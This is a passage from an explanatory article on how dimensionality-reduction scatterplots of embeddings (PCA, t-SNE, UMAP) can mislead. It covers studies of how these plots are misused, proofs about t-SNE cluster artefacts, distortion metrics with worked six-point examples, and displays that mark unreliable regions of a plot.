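Interviews like these can reveal reasons but not how common they are. The specialists were also likely to agree that misuse is a problem. The researchers recruited people who had written papers addressing it, and described their own findings to them before asking for an explanation.

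### Does misuse mean a wrong conclusion?

Jeon and colleagues defined misuse by the method and the task, and did not check individual plots against the original data. They acknowledge that this is coarse, since a setting such as perplexity can change how well a t-SNE plot supports a task. They could hardly account for such settings, because almost none of the papers reported them.

A rule that defines misuse by projection method can reject correct conclusions and allow unsupported ones. Starting t-SNE from a PCA layout can preserve more of the large-scale arrangement, so a conclusion about cluster distance from such a plot might be correct even though the rule counts it as misuse. The rule would also allow analysts to compare cluster distances in the PCA plot of Wikipedia paragraphs described earlier, which kept only 6.6% of the variance.

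The review therefore shows how often researchers relied on a method that gives no general assurance that their conclusion is correct, but not how many of those conclusions were false. Finding that out would require recomputing the distances or densities in the original data, or at least scoring each plot with the numerical checks covered in the next section. The finding that 44% of papers gave no reason for their choice of method does not depend on the suitability ratings.

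### PCA in four sciences

Visual analytics researchers build tools for looking at data, so their habits may not be typical. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, looked at other fields. (Jeon is an author of this review too, so the two do not provide fully independent judgements of what counts as inappropriate.)

They first analysed 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite the original source of a dimensionality reduction method. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods, but UMAP was among the top three in only two of the 20 fields, biology and medicine. Citations may understate the use of PCA, since authors often use a century-old technique without citing its origin.

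The researchers then read 71 papers closely, from biology, chemistry, business and physics. PCA was by far the most common method in this sample. One reason may be the number of dimensions in the data. Among papers that reported it, the average was 12 in physics and 19 in business, but 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. Two components can capture much more of the variation in 12 dimensions than in 2,000. Neural network embeddings are closer to the biological data in their number of dimensions.

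The most common task, found in 65% of the papers, was comparing clusters. Cashman and colleagues regard PCA as a poor choice for finding clusters, citing the same user study in which t-SNE and UMAP did best. PCA can only shrink distances, so a gap in the plot is real, but a compact patch may contain several clusters. Analysts may therefore miss clusters, which is the opposite of the error that t-SNE invites.

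One of the 71 papers, for example, tried to distinguish three species of turmeric and its relatives by their chemistry. PCA did not separate them clearly, but a method that used the species labels and seven components did. PCA's failure was not evidence that the species were chemically alike. The other method's success needs checking on new samples, because a method that uses the labels can find separating patterns in noise.

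Many papers used the plot as an informal test, which was the most common use of projections in the sample. In one, researchers measured honey with an "electronic tongue" and took the visible separation of groups in a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify the flower the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the original dimensions instead. For "cell", that would mean predicting the word's sense from the full vector and measuring accuracy on sentences the classifier had not seen.

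Other errors were unrelated to the choice between PCA and t-SNE. Some authors ran statistical tests on coordinates that the projection had already computed from the same data. Others divided a plot into quadrants and treated each as a cluster, or drew gridlines on t-SNE and UMAP plots as if the axes measured something. As in the visualisation papers, authors rarely reported settings. Most had probably used the defaults, but readers could not rule out that some had tried many settings and published the most convenient result.

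### Why strong clusters in a t-SNE plot prove little about the data

The evidence for t-SNE is strongest for finding clusters. Earlier theoretical work showed that sufficiently compact and well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in the plot. But analysts need to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the plot, and Bergam and colleagues examine that inference.

They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

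$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means almost none.

Their theorem covers any dataset of $n$ points divided into at least two clusters, each with more than one point. For any fraction $\varepsilon$ greater than 0 and up to 1, there is a second dataset, which they call an impostor, whose silhouette score is $\varepsilon$ times that of the first. t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both datasets at every perplexity.

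The proof uses two changes to the distances that don't affect t-SNE's output. The first is multiplying all distances by the same factor, since the widths $\sigma_i$ scale by that factor to compensate. The second, as described earlier, is adding a constant to all squared distances. Shrinking the distances and then adding a constant to their squares makes them almost equal. As they become more equal, the silhouette score falls smoothly towards zero, so it takes every value between its original value and zero.

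In the simplest example, half the points sit at one spot and the other half at another spot one unit away. Here $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the silhouette score is 1. An ideal t-SNE plot also shows two stacks of dots with a score of 1. Now add a constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points. This gives $a = \sqrt{C}$ and $b = \sqrt{1+C}$, and the score becomes

$$s = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{C}{1+C}}$$

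With $C = 99$, points in the same half are 9.95 apart, points in different halves are 10 apart, and the score is 0.005. The ideal plot is still two stacks of dots with a score of 1.

The theorem does not establish that a network's actual embeddings could be an impostor, because an impostor may need up to $n-1$ dimensions, or 7,499 for 7,500 uses of "cell". Many analysts also run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, although the researchers still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different cluster strengths. The theorem shows that a plot cannot reveal how strong the clusters are, but not that t-SNE invents them from nothing, because an impostor keeps each point's nearest neighbours.

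A theorem about t-SNE shows that any two plots it can produce from a given number of points can come from two datasets with almost identical distances. One experiment started with 200 equidistant points, which have no clusters, and changed the squared distances by about 1%. t-SNE drew strikingly different plots depending on the changes. Near-equal distances are common in high-dimensional data, so analysts need to know whether the small differences between them are meaningful.

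The groups in a projection are sometimes real. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that is unaffected by such a constant can recover groups that the noise would otherwise hide, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. The same property can reveal a weak but real pattern or magnify a trivial one, and the analyst has to check the original vectors to find out which has happened.

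A plot without visible clusters also doesn't prove that the data lack clusters. In one experiment, 400 points formed two clear clusters in a t-SNE plot until the researchers added a single point at the centre of the data. That point became the nearest neighbour of most others, and the two clusters merged. The researchers also found that adding 220 such points to language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics could halve the topics' silhouette score in the plot. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary data will rarely behave as badly.

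### Should analysts use these plots at all?

The dispute is sharpest in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and routinely plot the results with t-SNE or UMAP. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that these plots are of limited use even for exploration, because an analyst does not know in advance which properties of the data a plot will preserve. A striking feature, such as a link between two clusters, may therefore be an arbitrary distortion. They also found that the plots could lead to contradictory interpretations of the same data.

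Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this verdict depends on unsuitable measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But when they measured whether neighbours stay together and whether known classes remain intact, they found that the plots contained biologically relevant information. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which properties a plot must preserve to be useful.

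de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of the inventors of UMAP, compare these plots to microscopes: they are for noticing things that nobody thought to look for, which researchers should then test by other means. In their own work, plots had exposed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels. A false lead of this kind costs some time, whereas a false conclusion in a published paper can mislead other people. They add that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices and force every point into a category, yet attract less criticism.

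This defence applies better to exploration than to publication. Irizarry (2024, *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*) accepts UMAP as an exploratory tool but objects to presenting its plots as results. He drew 100 random points from a single bell-shaped distribution, and UMAP split them into separate groups that changed with each new sample. He also plotted genetic data from African Americans, Puerto Ricans, and European and West African populations. UMAP placed the African Americans and Puerto Ricans in two distinct clusters, with some individuals in the "wrong" one. PCA showed them spread between the European and West African groups without a clear break, as expected from their mixed ancestry.

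de Bodt and colleagues see publication differently. Few readers download a dataset, they argue, but anyone can examine a plot and notice something the authors missed. That works only if readers know which features to trust, and the interviews described above suggest that even regular users often don't. A published plot is easier to defend when the authors state what it can support, report the settings and test the main conclusion on the original data. For "cell", reading the sentences behind the dots provided such a test.

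## How is distortion measured, and can a high score mislead?

An analyst can test one conclusion by reading the sentences behind a sample of points. Quality metrics instead score the whole projection by comparing it with the original vectors. Most compare either distances, neighbourhoods or clusters. Analysts use them to choose between plots and to judge whether a plot is good enough to interpret. A low score is usually a good reason to reject a plot, but a misleading plot can still score well.

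### Distances

Stress measures how much the distances in the plot differ from the original ones. If $d_{ij}$ is the original distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between their dots, normalised stress is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A value of 0 means that every distance matches. Some researchers take the square root, which doesn't change how plots rank.

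Despite its name, normalised stress has no upper limit, and it depends on the size of the plot. Enlarging a plot increases every $\delta_{ij}$ without adding information about the data. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, compared MDS, t-SNE and random layouts of a small, well-known dataset. By resizing the plots, they could produce all six possible rankings of the three layouts, and at large sizes the random layout had the lowest stress. This matters in practice because some programs output pixel coordinates and others output numbers between 0 and 1.

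Their solution is to resize each plot to its own best size before scoring it. Scale-normalised stress multiplies all the plotted distances by a factor $\alpha$ and uses the value of $\alpha$ that gives the lowest result:

$$\min_{\alpha>0} \frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij}-\alpha\,\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

An older alternative, the Shepard goodness score, is the correlation between two rankings of all pairs of points, one by distance in the original space and one by distance in the plot. Resizing the plot doesn't change the order of its distances, so it doesn't change the score.

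### Neighbourhoods

Trustworthiness and continuity ignore the distances themselves and ask whether each point keeps its nearest neighbours. Here a false neighbour is among a point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the original space, and a missing neighbour is the reverse. The penalty for a false neighbour is its rank among the point's neighbours in the original space, where the nearest has rank 1, minus $k$. The penalty for a missing neighbour is its rank in the plot minus $k$. If $S_{\text{false}}$ and $S_{\text{missing}}$ are the totals of these penalties over all $n$ points, then

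$$\text{trustworthiness} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{false}}}{Z}, \qquad \text{continuity} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{missing}}}{Z}$$

where both scores use the same divisor,

$$Z = \frac{nk(2n-3k-1)}{2}$$

The penalty for a false neighbour grows the further down it is in the original ranking, and the penalty for a missing neighbour grows the further down it is in the plot's ranking. As long as $k$ is less than half of $n$, dividing by $Z$ keeps both scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

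In practice, scores near 0 are rare. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues, who proposed these measures in 2003 in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, estimated that randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.5 on either one. A trustworthiness of 0.75 is therefore only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

### Six points, one in the wrong group

Suppose that A, B and C are prison uses of "cell", and D, E and F are phone uses. To keep the arithmetic simple, all six lie along a line in the original space, at positions 0, 2, 5, 20, 22 and 25. The plot puts every dot at the same position as its point except C, which it moves from 5 to 29, just beyond the phone uses. For $k=2$, the neighbours are:

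| Point | Two nearest in the original | Two nearest in the plot | False neighbours (original rank) | Missing neighbours (rank in plot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | D (3) | C (5) |
| B | A, C | A, D | D (3) | C (5) |
| C | B, A | F, E | F (5), E (4) | B (4), A (5) |
| D | E, F | E, F | none | none |
| E | D, F | D, F | none | none |
| F | E, D | E, C | C (3) | D (3) |

Subtracting $k=2$ from each rank gives the penalties, which add up to $1+1+3+2+1=8$ for the false neighbours and $3+3+2+3+1=12$ for the missing neighbours. With $n=6$ and $k=2$, the divisor $Z$ is 30. Trustworthiness is $1-8/30=0.73$, and continuity is $1-12/30=0.60$.

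These scores describe the whole plot. Dividing one point's own penalties by $Z/n$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score for that point, and the score for the plot is simply the average of these. In this example, a point's score is 1 minus one fifth of its penalties:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
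| Continuity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The average doesn't show that C has the lowest possible score on both measures. Four points with a trustworthiness of 0.8 and two with 0.6 would have the same average, although none of them would be badly out of place. An average can hide even more in a larger plot. If 75 of the 7,500 uses of "cell" scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the plot would score 0.99, even though those 75 could be the uses an analyst wants to understand.

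Scores for single points can also mislead. D and E score 1 even though a prison use has joined their group, because that use is not among their two nearest neighbours. A and B score lower because D counts as a false neighbour, but no reader would think that D was close to them. With C gone, each has only one point nearby, so D is counted as the second neighbour despite its distance.

Neighbourhood scores also depend little on long distances. If the plot had kept C in its proper place and made the gap between the groups ten times wider, trustworthiness and continuity would both be 1. Such changes do affect stress. The plot with C in the wrong group has a normalised stress of 0.41, and doubling the plot's size raises this to 2.23. Its scale-normalised stress is 0.33 at either size.

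### Clusters

Steadiness and cohesiveness apply the same distinction to whole clusters. Steadiness measures whether groups in the plot are also groups in the original space, and cohesiveness measures whether the original groups stay together in the plot. In the six-point example, both would fall, steadiness because the plot shows C, D, E and F as one group, and cohesiveness because it splits up A, B and C.

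*Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* combines the two into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The 2026 paper notes that the calculation finds clusters with an algorithm based on nearest neighbours, which can handle irregular shapes, but that complicated cluster structures can confuse it.

Other cluster metrics use class labels. Distance consistency, for example, is the share of dots closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other class. Bae, Jeon and Seo point out in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior* (2025) that such metrics assume the classes are well separated in the original space. If they aren't, a plot that exaggerates the separation can score better than a faithful one.

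### Did the error arise in the neighbour graph or in the drawing?

The scores so far show that C is in the wrong place, but not why. t-SNE and UMAP first link neighbouring points into a graph and then place the dots to match it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) introduces two scores for the graph alone, so an analyst can compute them before drawing anything.

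Both scores use labels that stand for the clusters the analyst expects to see. The precision of a point is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between points $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ with the same label}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

Recall measures whether a point has enough links to others with its label. Let $t_i$ be the number of such points that it links to directly, $m_i$ the number that it doesn't link to directly, and $u_i$ the number that it cannot reach even through a chain of points with the same label. Then

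$$\text{recall}(i) = \frac{t_i}{t_i + \alpha\, m_i + (1-\alpha)\, u_i}$$

The analyst chooses $\alpha$ (unrelated to the resizing factor above) between 0 and 1. At 1, a perfect score requires a direct link to every point with the same label, while at 0 a chain of links is enough.

In the six-point example, linking each point to its two nearest neighbours in the original space connects A, B and C to one another, and D, E and F to one another. Precision and recall are both 1 for every point, so the graph was correct and the error arose when the algorithm placed the dots.

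The scores can also help in choosing settings, such as the perplexity in t-SNE. For three well-separated clusters of 50 points, a perplexity of 2 gave perfect precision but very low recall, and the plot broke each cluster into small pieces. At a perplexity of 5, each cluster was connected. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the link weight was between clusters.

Van der Hoorn and her co-authors used the scores to explain a confusing UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve fibres from eight bundles in the brain. One bundle appeared in two parts with another bundle between them. Its recall at $\alpha=0$ was very high, which showed that its fibres were connected in the graph, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. The split was therefore an artefact of the drawing. Some of the bundle's fibres also had lower precision because they had links to the bundle that seemed to divide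 it, so the two bundles really were close in the graph.

However, recall ignores link weights, so at $\alpha=0$ a single weak link could join two halves that are otherwise separate. The score would then overstate the error in a plot that separated them.

Another case involved recordings of six human activities. In the UMAP graph, only one activity was nearly separate, with 97% of its link weight going to recordings of the same activity. The other five formed two mixed groups. No drawing that matched this graph could have shown six clear clusters, so their absence was not an error in the drawing.

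### What precision and recall need from the labels

Every point needs a label, and labeling new embeddings by hand takes a lot of work. For "cell", someone would have to assign a sense to all 7,500 uses, not just to a sample from each cluster. A clustering algorithm can also generate labels from the original vectors, but the scores then depend on the choice of algorithm and how many clusters it looks for.

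The labels also have to match the structure that the analyst is asking about. For example, if every use of "phone" were labelled "telephone", recall could be low because the graph lacked links between the word's three grammatical clusters, even though the graph might represent the embeddings well. Precision may be low because the neighbourhoods are too large, the classes overlap in the data, or some labels are wrong. Trying several neighbourhood sizes can help test the first explanation, but the other two require a closer look at the data.

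### Plots that score well and still mislead

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, tested whether they could ruin a projection without lowering its score much. They started from an ordinary plot, such as one by t-SNE, and proceeded as follows:

1. They computed a quality score for each point and trained a neural network to predict it from the point's original vector and its position in the plot. They needed this stand-in because the usual way of training a network requires a score that changes smoothly as a dot moves, and trustworthiness does not.
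2. They froze this network and trained a second one to choose new positions with high predicted scores. For the first 10 of 1,000 passes through the data, the second network also had to imitate the original plot. After that, it could put the dots anywhere.
3. Alongside it, they trained a third network to reconstruct the original data from the new positions, which kept the training stable.

They applied this to a t-SNE plot of the activity recordings. When they trained the network to keep trustworthiness high, the dots collapsed towards a corner and the activities were hard to tell apart, yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02. In a similar attempt with continuity, the score fell by only 0.01.

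Jaccard similarity was harder to keep high. It is the number of points among the $k$ nearest neighbours in both spaces, divided by the number among them in at least one. In the six-point example, A has B and C as neighbours in the original and B and D in the plot, so its Jaccard similarity is 1/3. The average for all six points is 0.5, compared with a trustworthiness of 0.73. When Machado and his co-authors targeted this metric, it fell by almost 0.2, and the resulting plot was the least degraded of the four in that comparison.

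The formulas probably explain much of this difference. Suppose that a dataset has 5,000 points, that $k$ is 7, and that all seven of each point's neighbours in the plot are false. If each of them is 100 places past the cut-off in the original ranking, the penalties add up to 700 per point, and trustworthiness is

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 700}{7 \times (10{,}000 - 21 - 1)} \approx 0.98$$

Jaccard similarity would be 0 because the plot preserves none of the neighbours. The trustworthiness penalty is small because 100 places is not far in a ranking of 5,000. That can be reasonable if an analyst only wants to know roughly where a point belongs, but a reader could easily take a score of 0.98 to mean that almost all the neighbours are right.

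### How convincing the altered plots were

Most analysts would probably be suspicious of a plot whose dots had collapsed into a corner, so the researchers added five rounds of pulling linked dots together and pushing the others apart. The results looked more like ordinary projections, with rings, dumbbell shapes and clouds of outliers that did not exist in the data. The added rounds usually changed the scores very little and sometimes raised them.

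The 480 experiments covered six datasets, four projection methods, five targets (four metrics and a combination of them) and four values of $k$. Altering an Isomap plot of handwritten digits raised its trustworthiness from 0.763 to 0.910. Altering a t-SNE plot of the same digits lowered trustworthiness only from 0.951 to 0.935, but it lowered distance consistency from 0.804 to 0.515. An analyst who checked both metrics would have had a reason to doubt the altered t-SNE plot.

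The method did not work on a dataset of emails with only 57 dimensions, where scores consistently fell. In one t-SNE example, trustworthiness dropped from 0.873 to 0.574. Machado and colleagues attribute this to their networks being too large for such data. They also did not test whether people would draw different conclusions from the altered plots, but inferred this from a computed measure of how clearly the visible clusters separate.

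They conclude that a low score can rule a plot out, but a high score cannot show that the plot is faithful. The experiment supports the second claim well, since a single bad plot with a high score is enough to prove it. It doesn't show how often such plots occur in practice, and the researchers call the chances slim but not negligible.

A low score makes a plot unsuitable only for tasks that depend on the property the metric measures. For example, a t-SNE plot with high stress shows distances poorly but may still be good for finding neighbours.

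Milder failures do not require any deliberate manipulation. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* describes 2,000 points scattered at random on a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE produced patterns that were not in the data. Scale-normalised stress and trustworthiness barely distinguished the two plots. (The paper's alternative, the Gap Index, measures the empty areas between dots and appears in the next section.)

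*An evaluation framework for dimensionality reduction through sectional curvature* (2023) points out that a projection can make a folded sheet cross over itself and still keep most points next to their neighbours. A score that counts preserved neighbours then stays high even though the overall shape is wrong.

### The choice of k and metric

Replacing a visual judgement with a number removes one source of disagreement, but analysts still have to choose which number to compute. In the six-point example, changing $k$ from 2 to 1 raises trustworthiness from 0.73 to 0.83 and continuity from 0.60 to 0.88. This also reverses which score is lower, so the bigger problem seems to be missing neighbours at $k=2$ but false neighbours at $k=1$.

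The choice of $k$ can also change which method looks best. France and Akkucuk (2019), in *A Review, Framework and R toolkit for Exploring, Evaluating, and Comparing Visualizations*, compared projections of 1,000 points on a rolled-up sheet by the share of neighbours each one preserved. PCA did better than almost every other method when the results were averaged over all neighbourhood sizes. For neighbourhoods of 1 to 10 points, PCA did poorly, and a local version of MDS did best by far, even though its plot looked almost random.

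They also warn that this share rises with $k$ even if the plot is useless. Random placement preserves, on average, $k/(n-1)$ of the neighbours, and when $k$ includes all the other points, every plot scores 100%. They therefore subtract the chance level. The six-point plot preserves 7 of its 12 neighbours, or 58%, but random placement would preserve 40% on average.

No value of $k$ is generally accepted. Van der Hoorn and colleagues consider it an unresolved problem whether $k$ should match the perplexity in t-SNE or the number of neighbours in UMAP. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) argues that small neighbourhoods matter most when people interpret a plot. That makes sense for an analyst who wants to find the uses most like a given one. But if the phone sense of "cell" has 1,000 uses, a perfect score at $k=10$ would not show that they stay together as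 a group. Reporting scores for several values of $k$ would make it harder to pick one that makes the plot look good.

The choice of metrics can introduce a similar bias. Trustworthiness, continuity and Jaccard similarity all concern neighbourhoods, so a simple average of these three and stress would favour t-SNE and UMAP. An analyst who chose three distance metrics and one neighbourhood metric could conclude that MDS was better.

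### Selecting metrics that behave differently

Researchers often try to avoid this bias by choosing metrics from each of the three families. Bae and colleagues argue that a metric's family is a poor guide to its behaviour, and propose grouping metrics by how they rank projections. They made 300 projections of each of 96 datasets, choosing at random among 40 methods and their settings. They then ranked the projections by each metric, calculated how closely each pair of metrics agreed, and grouped metrics with similar rankings.

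The groups cut across the three families. The largest consisted mainly of neighbourhood metrics but also contained several cluster and distance metrics. From each of the five main groups, the researchers selected the metric that agreed most closely with the rest of its group. Their recommended set consists of:

- trustworthiness and continuity, combined into one metric;
- neighbour dissimilarity, another neighbourhood metric;
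- label-trustworthiness, a cluster metric that uses class labels;
- stress;
- KL divergence, the sum that t-SNE minimises.

An analyst with unlabelled embeddings must create labels before computing label-trustworthiness. Smelser and colleagues also found that KL divergence, like normalised stress, changes with the size of the plot, so both need versions that correct for scale.

To test the approach, Bae and her co-authors drew 200 random sets of metrics, with one metric per group, and compared how the sets ranked projections. With five or more groups, the rankings were more consistent than when they chose metrics entirely at random or balanced them across the three families. With four groups, the differences were not significant.

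This is good evidence that the procedure makes rankings depend less on who selects the metrics. The researchers interpret this consistency as a sign of less bias, but it does not show that the top-ranked projection is the most faithful, because the test had no independent measure of faithfulness.

Machado and colleagues also grouped metrics by correlation, and they looked at how the scores changed when they altered a plot. Normalised stress and two measures of distance correlation tended to get worse when the researchers altered plots in ways that kept neighbourhood scores high. Checking a distance metric alongside a neighbourhood metric therefore makes a misleading plot easier to spot. However, no single metric exposed every altered plot, and each improved in at least some cases.

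## How can a scatterplot mark its own unreliable regions?

A program can draw the errors of points or pairs of points on the plot, rather than average them into one score, so that an analyst sees where the errors are. It can colour the dots, the space around them, lines between them, or the gaps.

### Colouring the dots

The simplest display colours each dot by its own score. Heulot and colleagues describe a common version in which the colours run from yellow for low stress to red for high stress. A red dot's position is poor evidence of which points it resembles. But stress doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so a red dot may be too close to some points, too far from others, or both.

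Coloured dots also become hard to read when thousands of them overlap, and they give no information about the gaps.

### Colouring the space around each dot

In *Visualizing distortions and recovering topology in continuous projection techniques* (2007), Michaël Aupetit proposed colouring each dot's Voronoi cell, the part of the plot closer to that dot than to any other. Voronoi cells fill the plot without overlapping, so their colours are easier to see than those of small dots.

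The colour can represent any measure of a point. Two of Aupetit's measures add up how much the projection has lengthened or shortened the distances from a point to all the others. If a cell has a high value for lengthening, the analyst should look elsewhere in the plot for similar points. If it has a high value for shortening, some of the surrounding points may not be similar to the one in the cell.

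The size of a Voronoi cell can mislead, because isolated points have the largest cells and attract the most attention, whatever their scores. In the six-point example from the previous section, the dots lie along a line, with A at 0, B at 2, D at 20, E at 22, F at 25 and the misplaced C at 29. B's cell is 10 units wide because B has empty space on one side, while E's is only 2.5 units wide. B's score therefore covers four times as much of the line as E's, although each describes a single point.

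### Separating false from missing neighbours

Lespinats and Aupetit (2011), in *CheckViz*, combined two measures in one colour, so that a reader can see which kind of error affects each part of the plot. They chose a perceptually uniform colour scale, meaning that equal differences in error should look about equally large. With trustworthiness and continuity as the two measures, the colours work as follows:

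| Colour | Error | What to conclude | Six-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Little of either kind | The nearest dots are mostly true neighbours | D, E |
| Green | Missing neighbours | Some similar points lie elsewhere in the plot | A, B (mostly) |
| Purple | False neighbours | Some nearby dots do not belong there | None |
| Black | Both | The dot's position is unreliable | C |

F has mild errors of both kinds, so its cell would be pale grey.

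*Reflections on Dimensionality Reduction for Visual Analytics* (Aupetit, 2017) lists three conclusions about groups that the colours can also support: that a cluster exists in the original data, that two classes really overlap, and that two clusters are really separate. An overlap is more credible if the area has few false neighbours, because false neighbours make distant classes appear mixed. A gap is more credible if the dots on either side have few missing neighbours, because the projection then probably hasn't torn one cluster in two. In Aupetit's example of 1,000 oil-flow measurements with 12 dimensions each, the colours indicated that two classes were separate in the original space.

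White isn't a guarantee, however. D and E are white although C has joined their group.

The background between groups is even easier to misread. The gap in the six-point plot runs from B to D. B's Voronoi cell colours the left half greenish, and D's leaves the right half white. Each colour is based on the neighbours of one dot, so neither describes the gap, but a reader could easily conclude that the projection distorted only the left half. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* reports that CheckViz's designers acknowledge both this problem and the bias towards large cells.

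### Smoothed error maps

One way to reduce both problems is to let the colour fade out away from the dots. Martins, Coimbra and colleagues (2014), in *Visual Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Quality for Parameterized Projections*, do this with an error based on distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the original distance between two points and $\delta_{ij}$ is their distance in the plot, the error for the pair is

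$$e_{ij} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\max \delta} - \frac{d_{ij}}{\max d}$$

where each maximum is the longest distance in that space. A positive error means that the pair is too far apart, and a negative one that it is too close. In the six-point example, the longest distance is 29 in the plot and 25 in the original. A and C have an error of $29/29 - 5/25 = 0.8$, while C and F have an error of $4/29 - 20/25 = -0.66$.

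A point's total error is the sum of the absolute values of its errors. The total is 3.0 for C and between 0.5 and 1.2 for the other points. C also causes part of the other points' error. For example, A and F are 25 apart in both spaces, but their error is $-0.14$ because moving C increased the longest distance in the plot.

The program then colours each pixel by a weighted average of the errors of nearby dots. The analyst controls how far the colour spreads and how much it blurs. With light blurring, a plot of 2,300 small image patches showed three small spots of high error and one larger area. Stronger blurring removed the three spots but kept the larger area. A blurred map is useful for finding broad regions to distrust, but it can hide a few badly misplaced points, so an analyst should also view it with little or no blur.

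Martins, Minghim and Telea (2015), in *Explaining Neighborhood Preservation for Multidimensional Projections*, used a similar map to question a link between two groups. They coloured each point in a plot of image patches by the share of neighbours it had lost. At $k=180$, a narrow bridge of dots with very high error connected a small group to a much larger one, while the small group had very low error. They suspected that the groups were separate in the original space and that the bridge was an artefact. When they selected a point beside the border, its nearest true neighbours were all on its side, which supports this explanation.

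The measured error also depends on the choice of $k$. At $k=30$, error was high almost everywhere, and at $k=500$, most of the high-error patches inside the large group had shrunk to a few outliers. It makes sense to check whether a region's colour persists across several values of $k$ before trusting or rejecting that region.

### Lines between misplaced points

A coloured region can show that points have missing neighbours, but not where those neighbours are. In the six-point plot, A and B are green because C is missing from their neighbourhood, but nothing connects them to C. Lines can show where missing neighbours are by joining them to the points they belong near.

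Martins and colleagues use lines for both kinds of error. For false neighbours, they connect each dot to the dots around it and darken a line if the two dots it joins should be further apart. If dark lines form a star around one dot, and the dots at the tips have otherwise light lines, the dot in the centre is probably the misplaced one.

A scatterplot can show missing neighbours by drawing lines between the pairs that it places much too far apart, such as the worst 1%. Thousands of separate lines would be unreadable, so lines that follow similar routes are bundled together. A dark bundle between two groups suggests that some of their points belong closer together, and the analyst should compare the original data at its two ends.

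Four projection methods produced similar maps of total error and of false neighbours for the image patches, but the bundles showed that two of the methods had many more serious missing neighbours than the others.

Colange, Vuillon and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpreting Distortions in Dimensionality Reduction by Superimposing Neighbourhood Graphs* that bundling has a drawback. Their own method draws two pictures, one linking every dot to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot and the other linking it to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space. White lines join true neighbours, green and blue lines join false ones, and orange and red lines join missing ones.

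In a plot of 200 handwritten digits, two 2s appeared among 3s, 4s, 6s and 8s. Red lines connected them to the main group of 2s, showing that the projection had wrongly separated them from it. Many white lines within the main group showed that it belonged together, despite a gap down the middle that looked like a boundary between two clusters. Bundling the lines made those from the separated pair hard to follow, because they bent where they crossed lines from the 6s. The researchers suggest drawing the reliable lines first and letting the analyst add the more distorted ones gradually.

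### The Gap Index

Readers recognise clusters by the gaps between them, yet all these displays start from errors in the positions of points. The Gap Index, which Ros, Arleo and Paulovich introduced in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, measures the gaps themselves. The calculation has four steps:

1. Connect the dots into triangles that cover the plot out to its outermost dots. The method, Delaunay triangulation, produces triangles that do not overlap and have no dots inside them, and it avoids thin triangles as far as possible.
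2. For each triangle, find the area of the triangle that the same three points form in the original space. The three distances between them are enough. If these are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $s$ is half their sum, the area is $\sqrt{s(s-a)(s-b)(s-c)}$.
3. Divide each area by the total area of all the triangles in the same space. This gives the triangle's share of the plot, $p$, and its share of the original, $o$.
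4. Compare the two shares:

$$D = \frac{p-o}{\max(p,o)}$$

$D$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The display colours a triangle red if it takes up too large a share of the plot ($D$ above 0), blue if it takes up too small a share ($D$ below 0), and yellow if the shares match.

Suppose that a prison use, a biology use and a phone use of "cell" form a triangle across the gap between the three senses, and that their original distances are 3, 4 and 5. Then $s=6$, and the original area is $\sqrt{6 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 6$. If all the original triangles have a total area of 200, this one has a share of 3%. If it covers 12% of the plot, then

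$$D = \frac{0.12-0.03}{0.12} = 0.75$$

The triangle is red, which means that the gap looks too large compared with the rest of the plot. If the shares were reversed, $D$ would be $-0.75$ and the triangle would be blue, meaning that the three uses look too close together.

The overall index averages the size of $D$ across all triangles, ignoring its sign, and weights each triangle by the larger of its two shares. This simplifies to

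$$\text{Gap Index} = \frac{\sum |p-o|}{\sum \max(p,o)}$$

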